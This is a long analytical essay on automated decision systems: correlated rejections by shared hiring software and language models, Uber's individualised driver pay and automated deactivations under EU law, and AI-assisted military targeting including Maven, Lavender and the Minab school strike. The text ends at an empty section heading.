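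Machine learning makes arbitrary rules quite likely, because a model can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Creel and Hellman imagine a dataset where the few Williams College graduates all happened to be terrible employees. Software trained on it might reject Williams graduates at every employer that uses it, whatever their other qualifications.

Standard fairness tests can miss cases where shared software rejects the same people at every employer, because most of these tests compare groups. Suppose the software recommends half the men, half the women and half of every racial group, but recommends the same people to every employer. It would pass a test of equal selection rates even though the people it rejects never get an interview.

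The hardest question for this argument is who commits the wrong. If 500 employers each act permissibly, it's odd to say that together they have wronged someone, especially as none of them can see the other 499 rejections. The supplier is a better candidate because it can see the pattern, profits from selling to all 500, and could change the software for all of them at once. But US discrimination law gives the imagined Williams graduate no claim against either the employers or the supplier.

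### The same mistakes, distributed differently

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one system that gives the same answer each time, the probability is 20 per cent.

The average applicant is no worse off under the shared system. Among a million good applicants, there are two million wrongful rejections either way. When employers decide independently, these are spread over about 890,000 people, and probably nobody is rejected by all ten employers. Under the shared system, all ten reject the same 200,000 people, and none reject the other 800,000.

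Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect. They divide the observed rate of systemic failure, meaning the share of people who fail with every decision-maker, by the rate one would expect if the decisions were independent:

ratio = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate *k*)

Here *k* is the number of decision-makers. A ratio of 1 means there is no more systemic failure than chance would produce, and a ratio above 1 means that failures fall on the same people more often than they would by chance. The table gives the ratio for the ten employers and adds a more accurate shared system, which wrongly rejects only 5 per cent of good applicants.

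| System | Wrongful rejections per good applicant | Good applicants rejected by all ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, 20% error | 2 | 0.00001% | 1 |
| Shared system, 20% error | 2 | 20% | about 2 million |
| Shared system, 5% error | 0.5 | 5% | 512 billion |

The ratio rises enormously between the last two rows, even though the more accurate system shuts out far fewer people. The ratio measures how strongly failures coincide, not how much harm they do, so a regulator would also need the percentage of people shut out.

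Human recruiters were never fully independent either. Many share the same prejudices, and many dislike a long gap in a CV. If the ten employers all followed a common judgment on one good applicant in ten and decided independently on the rest, about 2 per cent of good applicants would be rejected by all ten. That is a tenth of the shared system's 20 per cent, but about 200,000 times the figure for full independence.

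### What researchers have measured

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses data from pymetrics, a company that tests applicants with online games. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, based on how they had played. It reused each applicant's game results for applications in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone throughout that period.

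Among people who applied for four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10 per cent from all four. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent would give about 3 per cent, though this comparison is rough because rates varied by position. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and the models recommended rejecting 4 per cent of them, about 21 people, from all ten.

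The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, though passing usually meant only that a human might look at the application. But among positions similar to those a person had actually applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the outcomes had been independent.

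For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. This is weaker evidence about human recruiters than it seems, because the economists made the fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters would often reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics data has no independent measure of ability, so it can't show how many people who failed everywhere would have done the job well.

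The same data shows how a supplier's overall figures can hide discrimination. US regulators look more closely when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the threshold. But in 10.6 per cent of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell below the threshold by a statistically significant margin.

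Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

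They also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, but the result suggests that 20 models give applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

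In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where the similarity comes from. They tested ten language models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a program that continues text into a useful assistant. Each model chose between two invented job applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other applicant.

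Post-training raised systemic exclusion from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. If each model had decided by an independent coin toss, the rate would have been about 1 per cent. Much of the rise probably came from better judgment, since applicants' qualifications explained more of the models' choices after post-training. But the models also became less favourable to older applicants. Exclusion averaged 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger applicants with the same qualifications.

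This resembles the age bias alleged against Workday, but Bone and colleagues did not test Workday's products. They tested fairly small models on short invented profiles instead of full CVs.

### What if the software is better than the recruiters?

An employer could reply that the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer, and managers who overruled it more often than others got worse results.

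In the table of ten employers, the shared system with a 5 per cent error rate produces a quarter as many wrongful rejections as the independent recruiters. Of a million good applicants, it accepts 950,000 at all ten employers and rejects the other 50,000 at all ten. If ten rejections harm a person ten times as much as one, the shared system is clearly better. But the harm is probably much greater than that, because someone rejected by one employer can take another job, while someone rejected by all ten may run out of savings and find that the growing gap in their CV puts off the next employer.

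Employers may be worse off too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that each firm can gain by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm even though the firms would hire better people if they all kept their own recruiters. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and the second firm takes the best remaining candidate on its list.

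A simpler version of the model shows why. One candidate is outstanding and the others are ordinary. A firm's own recruiters spot the outstanding candidate 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. The algorithm succeeds 80 per cent of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, depending on what its rival does.

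| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, down from 42 per cent when both used their own recruiters. If the algorithm misses the candidate, both firms do, whereas a second team of recruiters might have spotted someone the first team missed. The chance that one of the firms hires this person is highest, at 92 per cent, when only one of them uses the algorithm.

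The result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than the firms' own recruiters. In this example, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm if its accuracy is above 84 per cent. The theorem does not show that real hiring software falls in the harmful range. It does show that an employer cannot tell whether the software is harmful just by comparing its own hiring before and after adopting it. That comparison could show a real improvement for the employer but miss the loss that appears once competitors buy the same product.

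Simulations by Kim and colleagues complicate the case for variety. When every firm had one job to fill, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models from different companies, even though these models made more similar mistakes than a random mix did. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all firms used the same model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. That average excludes applicants who got no job. The number of jobs was the same in every simulation, so sharing a model mainly changed who was hired and how much choice they had.

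### Drawing lots among acceptable applicants

Creel and Hellman want to break up the pattern of repeated rejections instead of trying to find every arbitrary rule. Often several models are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. They recommend keeping a set of such models and picking one at random for each decision.

Suppose there are five models, and each wrongly rejects a different fifth of the good applicants. Each employer still rejects 20 per cent of them, so it is no less accurate. But a given good applicant is now rejected only when an employer draws the one model that wrongly rejects them, and the chance of this happening at all ten employers is 0.2<sup>10</sup> again. The remedy works this well only if the models make different mistakes. If all five reject the same 5 per cent of good applicants, no draw will help those people, and the measurements of language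 models suggest that such overlap is common.

An employer can also draw lots among the applicants themselves, after removing those who clearly can't do the job. This helps even if all the models agree, but when their scores help predict job performance, a lottery selects fewer good workers on average. Say ten employers each have 20 interview places for the same 100 acceptable applicants, half of whom would do the job well. Among the 20 with the highest scores, 60 per cent would do it well, compared with an average of 50 per cent among 20 drawn by lot.

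- **Ranking by score:** each employer interviews 12 people who would do well. The same 20 applicants get every interview and the other 80 get none.
- **A full lottery:** each employer interviews 10 people who would do well, on average. About 89 of the 100 applicants get at least one interview.
- **A partial lottery for four of the 20 places:** each employer interviews about 11.5 people who would do well, if the top 16 are as good on average as the top 20. Each of the other 84 applicants has about a 39 per cent chance of an interview somewhere.

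The partial lottery seems worthwhile in this example, where it loses half a good interviewee per vacancy. The loss would be greater for jobs where the best applicants are far better than the rest, or where a bad appointment is dangerous. If the scores are biased against older people, a lottery reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the bias still influences the places filled by score and may affect who counts as acceptable.

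An employer that introduces a lottery alone takes on all the disadvantages, while many of the applicants it helps will end up working for someone else. The supplier is better placed to introduce one for all its customers, provided it makes a separate draw for each employer. Using a single draw for an applicant at every employer would recreate the original problem. The supplier would also have to record each draw, because otherwise a rejected applicant could not tell whether they had lost the draw or someone had decided to reject them and preferred not to explain why.

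## Uber: pay and dismissal decided driver by driver

Uber's ride-hailing app can offer a different amount for every trip, so drivers who do similar work may have no common rate of pay to argue about. This is nearly the opposite of the danger posed by shared hiring software, which can give one applicant the same answer at hundreds of companies.

### From a tariff to an offer

When Uber started in Britain, it calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%, so a driver who knew the fare also knew Uber's share. The company introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, an Oxford study of British drivers, that the passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Uber's software calculates both from the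 pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

After a passenger accepts a price, Uber's software chooses a driver and sends an offer, which the driver has a few seconds to accept before the trip goes to someone else. The offer does not show what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. Since the winter of 2024–25, the app has shown drivers Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

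In a minicab office with a published tariff, the dispatcher decided who got a job but not what it paid. Dispatchers could still be unfair, for instance by saving airport runs for friends, but other drivers could find out. Setting a separate rate for each job would have taken too much of a manager's time. The Oxford study covers about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. At one minute per trip, pricing them by hand would have taken one manager 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half working years.

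Suppose a passenger pays £24 for a trip. Under the old 25 per cent commission, any driver would have received £18. Now the app offers driver A £17, and Uber keeps £7. If A were busy, the app would offer £15 to driver B, who is parked next to A, and Uber would keep £9. B would see only the £15 and could not tell whether it reflected a low fare, the traffic or B's habit of accepting almost every trip. A might feel underpaid too, without knowing that B would have been offered less.

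WFDD (2023), a US public radio station, reported that two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room to compare offers. They saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more pay, and they could only guess why. A few offers prove little, since the jobs were not quite identical and prices can change from moment to moment.

Uber has denied that it tailors fares to individual drivers. But its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Such targeting could lower some drivers' hourly pay even if each trip has a single price, because the software could learn who accepts poorly paid trips and send them more of these.

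### What the drivers' records show

Individual drivers see too few offers to detect a pattern, so Binns and colleagues combined many drivers' records. British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, requested the data on the drivers' behalf and typically received 40 to 45 files for each driver. The files had no common identifier for trips, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their timestamps.

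The table compares the figures before and after dynamic pricing. Pay is adjusted for inflation and excludes drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
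| Uber's income per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a trip. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that time spent logged in and available for work counts too. Hourly pay fell by 14 per cent on the tribunal's definition but by only 3 per cent on Uber's. These figures imply that the time Uber pays for shrank from about 60 to 53 per cent of working time as the tribunal defined it.

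Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between trips. Individual pricing may have contributed to these waits, but so may recruitment, since drivers in the study complained that Uber had brought in thousands of new drivers. Extra drivers cost the company almost nothing while they wait, and passengers get a car sooner.

Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). A spokesman had earlier said that very high shares on single trips disappear when averaged over a week, and that the company's overall share had been stable for years. The study's mean of 25 per cent supports this, but it gives cheap and expensive trips equal weight. Suppose Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. Its mean share is 25 per cent, but it collects £17, whereas a flat 25 per cent of the £50 total would be £12.50.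 Binns and colleagues found that Uber's percentage did rise with the fare, and that on some cheap trips the company paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

The 38 per cent rise in Uber's income per hour of driving is weaker evidence of an effect from dynamic pricing. The "before" figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, including a year when the commission was still 20 per cent. Retail prices also rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, so if the study did not adjust the 38 per cent figure for inflation, much of the rise only reflects higher prices.

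Of the 114 drivers with records for the full years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Hours worked and years of experience did not explain the split, though the drivers who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

To measure how predictable pay was, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, scoring 0.84. When a model trained on 2022 trips was used to predict 2023 pay, it scored −54, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned about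 how much a trip should pay became much less useful.

The full results are less clear-cut. A model trained on 2019 data predicted 2024 pay with a score of 0.83, which should not have happened if dynamic pricing had made all older experience useless. Uber changed how it recorded some fare data in 2022, which may have spoiled the models trained on that year's data. A model trained on 2023 data also predicted 2024 pay well, at 0.89, so pay had not become random. But the models used more than 60 variables and many drivers' trips, and a single driver has far less data to learn from.

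The sample is also small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people with grievances were probably more likely to join the study. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. The evidence that Uber's share now varies widely from trip to trip is much stronger, because Uber's own records show it directly.

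### Wage discrimination or efficient pricing?

The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls such practices "algorithmic wage discrimination". *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) defines this as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition includes decisions about who gets which work, because these also determine hourly earnings.

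Dubal compares setting pay driver by driver to price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. A platform can similarly pay each worker as little as that worker will accept. It has data on what drivers have accepted before, while they can only guess how it sets their pay. Dubal argues that this conflicts with the spirit of equal pay laws and makes work resemble gambling. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver called Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. In some weeks his friends were offered a bonus like this and he wasn't.

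This objection would still apply if the errors were corrected. Dubal describes cameras in vans delivering for Amazon that wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers bonuses. A White House document treated the mistake as the harm. For Dubal, the deeper problem is that the payment system makes people's income depend on automated scores, which better cameras would not change.

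The economic case for flexible pay is that a single tariff leaves some passengers without a car. No driver will take a trip at two in the morning to a suburb with no return passengers unless it pays more. Higher pay during a rainstorm also brings more drivers onto the road. With perfect information, a company could go further and pay each driver just enough to accept a trip. Kala (2025) compares this to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each buyer the most they would pay.

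In the following example, three passengers each pay £16 for similar trips. Three drivers are nearby, and the least they would accept is £8, £11 and £14.

| Pay offered | Trips completed | Uber keeps | Drivers' gain above their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 to everyone | 1 | £8 | £0 |
| £11 to everyone | 2 | £10 | £3 |
| £14 to everyone | 3 | £6 | £9 |
| £8, £11 and £14 individually | 3 | £15 | £0 |

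If Uber must pay every driver the same, it earns the most by offering £11, and one passenger gets no ride. If it can make each driver a different offer, all three passengers get rides and the combined gain rises from £13 to £15, but Uber gets all of it. A legal minimum of £14 would also get all three passengers a ride, and most of the gain would go to the drivers. With a minimum above £16, there would be no trips.

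Real platforms cannot read drivers' minds, and a driver who has a rival's app open can turn down a bad offer. But the example shows that the efficiency argument is partly about who should get the gains. The argument is strong for pay that varies with time and place, since the same reasons apply to every driver nearby and a platform could publish the rate. It is much weaker for paying two drivers in the same street differently because one of them is more desperate.

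Dubal proposes a ban that workers could not sign away. If it applied to everything in the definition, it would also prohibit extra pay for driving in a rainstorm. A narrower ban could stop platforms from using a driver's personal history to set pay, but they could get around it by sending the worst trips to the drivers most likely to accept them. A workable ban would also have to cover how platforms allocate trips, where they have better reasons to treat drivers differently, such as giving a driver who wants to go home a trip in that direction.

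### Two signatures in Kraków

Uber calls closing a driver's account "deactivation". For someone who gets most of their work through the app, it amounts to dismissal.

Several drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Uber said its software only flagged suspected fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

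The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the review by its risk team in Kraków, Poland, to be much more than symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, notes the lack of personal contact with the drivers. The deactivations therefore counted as decisions made by software alone, which European data protection law generally forbids when they seriously affect someone.

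The two courts judged the same procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. It is easier for a company to write a rule that two people must agree than to show that they looked at anything besides the software's warning, had enough time, and sometimes decided that the software was wrong. A reviewer who never speaks to the driver will also have trouble discovering an innocent explanation, such as a closed road that forced a detour.

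The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers about the automated decisions and explain the logic behind them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed for that explanation. In a companion case decided the same day, British drivers sought information about how the company matched them with passengers, calculated upfront prices and averaged their ratings. The court treated automated matching and pricing as decisions that could also require an explanation.

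In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling requiring it to give the drivers an explanation, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, almost €825 million, over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, says that no human took part in suspending drivers for suspected fraud, or in suspending or permanently deactivating them for low ratings. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has since stopped the violations.

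Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The fine is based on Uber's worldwide turnover. None of it goes to the drivers, so a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

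The error rate of such decisions is uncertain. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These figures are self-reported, but even if the true share of mistakes were half as large, a short review before deactivation would spare many people a loss of income.

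### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted new rules for such companies in October 2024. The Platform Work Directive covers app-based work in general, which the European Commission estimates about 43 million people do in the EU. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The rules on automated systems also protect people who are genuinely self-employed:

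- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which factors count.
- Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.
- Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.
- Workers can demand an explanation of important decisions and have a human review them. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.
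- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they change their systems, and give workers a private channel for talking to each other.

The directive treats dismissal more strictly than pay. Software may still set the price of every trip, provided the platform discloses the main factors, their relative importance, and how a worker's own data and behaviour affect the result. The difference is reasonable, since no company could have a person approve millions of prices a day. But a general description of the system doesn't explain individual offers, so two drivers could both read it and still not know why one of them gets £2 less.

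Only four of the 27 member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, an article on the Hungarian news site 444, that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

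Until a country has passed such a law, its workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. Unions warn in Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026) that some governments may use the new laws to lower existing standards.

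### Why drivers cannot easily fight pay together

A deactivated driver knows what has happened and has lost enough to make a complaint worthwhile. The French drivers could also see that their cases were similar, and 171 of them complained together. A driver who gets a low offer has none of these advantages.

If Uber paid drivers 50p less per trip than a fair tariff would, none of them would hire a lawyer over 50p. The drivers in the Oxford study supplied an average of about 5,800 trips each, so the loss would come to £2,900 per driver, or £290 million for 100,000 drivers. But each driver would have to show the fair price of each trip, and Uber could give a different explanation every time, such as light traffic, a closer driver or a passenger who seemed likely to cancel.

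A rule that applies to everyone is much easier to challenge. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the food delivery company Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. Once that rule was known, everyone could see what was wrong with it without examining each rider's earnings. Similarly, a single flaw in Robodebt's averaging invalidated hundreds of thousands of debts. If Deliveroo had instead offered strikers slightly worse shifts for a few weeks, and varied the reduction from rider to rider, they might never have noticed.

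Differences between drivers can also obstruct collective claims about their legal status. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a Dutch union's attempt to have all Uber drivers treated as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling*. Some drivers had supported Uber in the case. They may well prefer self-employment, but drivers without a common status find it harder to bargain over a common wage.

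The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, is slightly too pessimistic in concluding that workers cannot meaningfully challenge dynamic pay individually or collectively, because Binns and colleagues found a pattern. But they needed two years, a specialised non-profit and the consent of hundreds of drivers, and they still could not establish why 93 drivers lost and 21 gained.

Uber could answer the question far more easily. An auditor with access to its software could take a sample of past trips, keep the route, time and traffic the same, and replace one driver's history with another's. If the offer changed, that would show that the software uses the driver's history as well as the trip to set pay. The auditor would also have to check whether drivers who accept low offers later receive worse trips, which a test of prices alone would miss. The Platform Work Directive entitles workers' representatives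 to an expert's help, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for it. How much the expert can find out will depend on whether national laws require platforms to give access to the pricing software or only to describe it.

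## Military targeting: from the Gaza war to the 2026 war on Iran

The Amsterdam appeal court asked whether Uber's reviewers in Kraków had looked at anything besides the software's warning. The same question arises when an officer approves an airstrike that software helped prepare, but the people at the target cannot ask for a review.

### From sensor to strike

The US military's main targeting software is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds with several partners. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe roughly these steps:

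1. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals supply data. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Someone searches the data for possible targets. Image-recognition software now does this first and draws a yellow box around each object it picks out.
3. Analysts combine the sources to work out what the object is.
4. Officers and military lawyers remove anything that is not a lawful target and rank the rest.
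5. Someone matches each target with an aircraft, missile or gun. Maven suggests options and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
7. A unit fires, and analysts assess the damage.

Analysts' time used to limit steps two, three and five. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The data also sat in separate systems, and some of it reached analysts as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that 97 per cent of the time went on assembling data and 3 per cent on analysing it.

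By Cukor's figures, an analyst spent 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift analysing. If software assembles all the information, the same analyst can spend ten hours on one target or 18 minutes on each of 33 targets. Commanders choose between these uses of the time, and so far they have mostly wanted more targets.

Probasco gives the best-known measure of how much staff time Maven saves. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that many regard as the most efficient in US history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

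The exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, so they tested speed fairly well but were a poor check on whether anyone would notice that a barracks had become a school. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. The software has probably improved since then.

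### Lavender and the 20-second check

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program used during Israel's war in Gaza. The program scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war it listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved the list for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. The article also reported that the human check of a target took about 20 seconds.

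One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list contained some 3,700 people who were not militants, and confirming that targets were male would not have removed any of the men among them.

The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant and often bombed these men at home. A mistake about one man could therefore kill his whole family.

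The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that every target meets the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they did rather than the rules the military cited. The military has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one, which would help settle the matter.

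Israel used another program, the Gospel, to recommend buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software had produced 100 in one day in 2021.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to Newsweek's analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After three weeks the US campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The monitoring group Airwars found that the two countries declared more targets in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition against the Islamic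 State did in its first six months, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*.

A senior officer had to approve every target before it went on a strike list, according to Harici, a Turkish news site summarising CNN's reporting. One officer approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many officers shared this work or how long they took. The table shows how much these two figures matter.

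| Who reviews 1,000 targets | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One officer for 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| Ten officers, one 12-hour shift each | 7 minutes |
| 50 officers, one 12-hour shift each | 36 minutes |
| Ten officers, 60 eight-hour days before the war | 4.8 hours |

The last row is probably closest to the truth for the opening day, because planners can list a naval base or a headquarters years in advance. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes. The 86-second figure therefore poorly describes how the US approved those targets. Officers have much less time for targets that appear during a war, such as a missile launcher on a lorry. If 400 of these appeared in a day, ten officers would have 18 minutes for each.

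Central Command had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war began, according to an NPR report cited in Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. To check every target from the first day in a 12-hour shift, that person would have had 43 seconds for each. Congress created a Pentagon office for this work in 2022, but Hegseth cut its staff and budget. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved the civilian protection mission as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority.

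### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

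Some of the facts do not depend on anonymous officials. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next to the school that day, and fragments consistent with the same weapon. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The school building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images show that it gained a fence, three public entrances and a sports field between 2013 and 2016. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

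Most of the explanation for the mistake comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the press. They said the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and that officers at Central Command used this label without checking it against recent images. The Washington Post (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Kaine cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019, and asks why the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a target.

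According to Harici, two of CNN's sources claimed that the target database displayed automated warnings that the intelligence was obsolete, and that senior commanders' decision to ignore these warnings contributed directly to the strike. If this is right, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, does not explain this part of the story, because people with the authority to act on a correct automated warning ignored it.

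The Pentagon could have set up the database to refuse any target with outdated intelligence until someone had examined a recent image. At ten minutes per target, checking all of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. That is little work, especially since the attackers chose when to start the war. But an image might not be enough. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of verifying a target.

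### What part did AI play?

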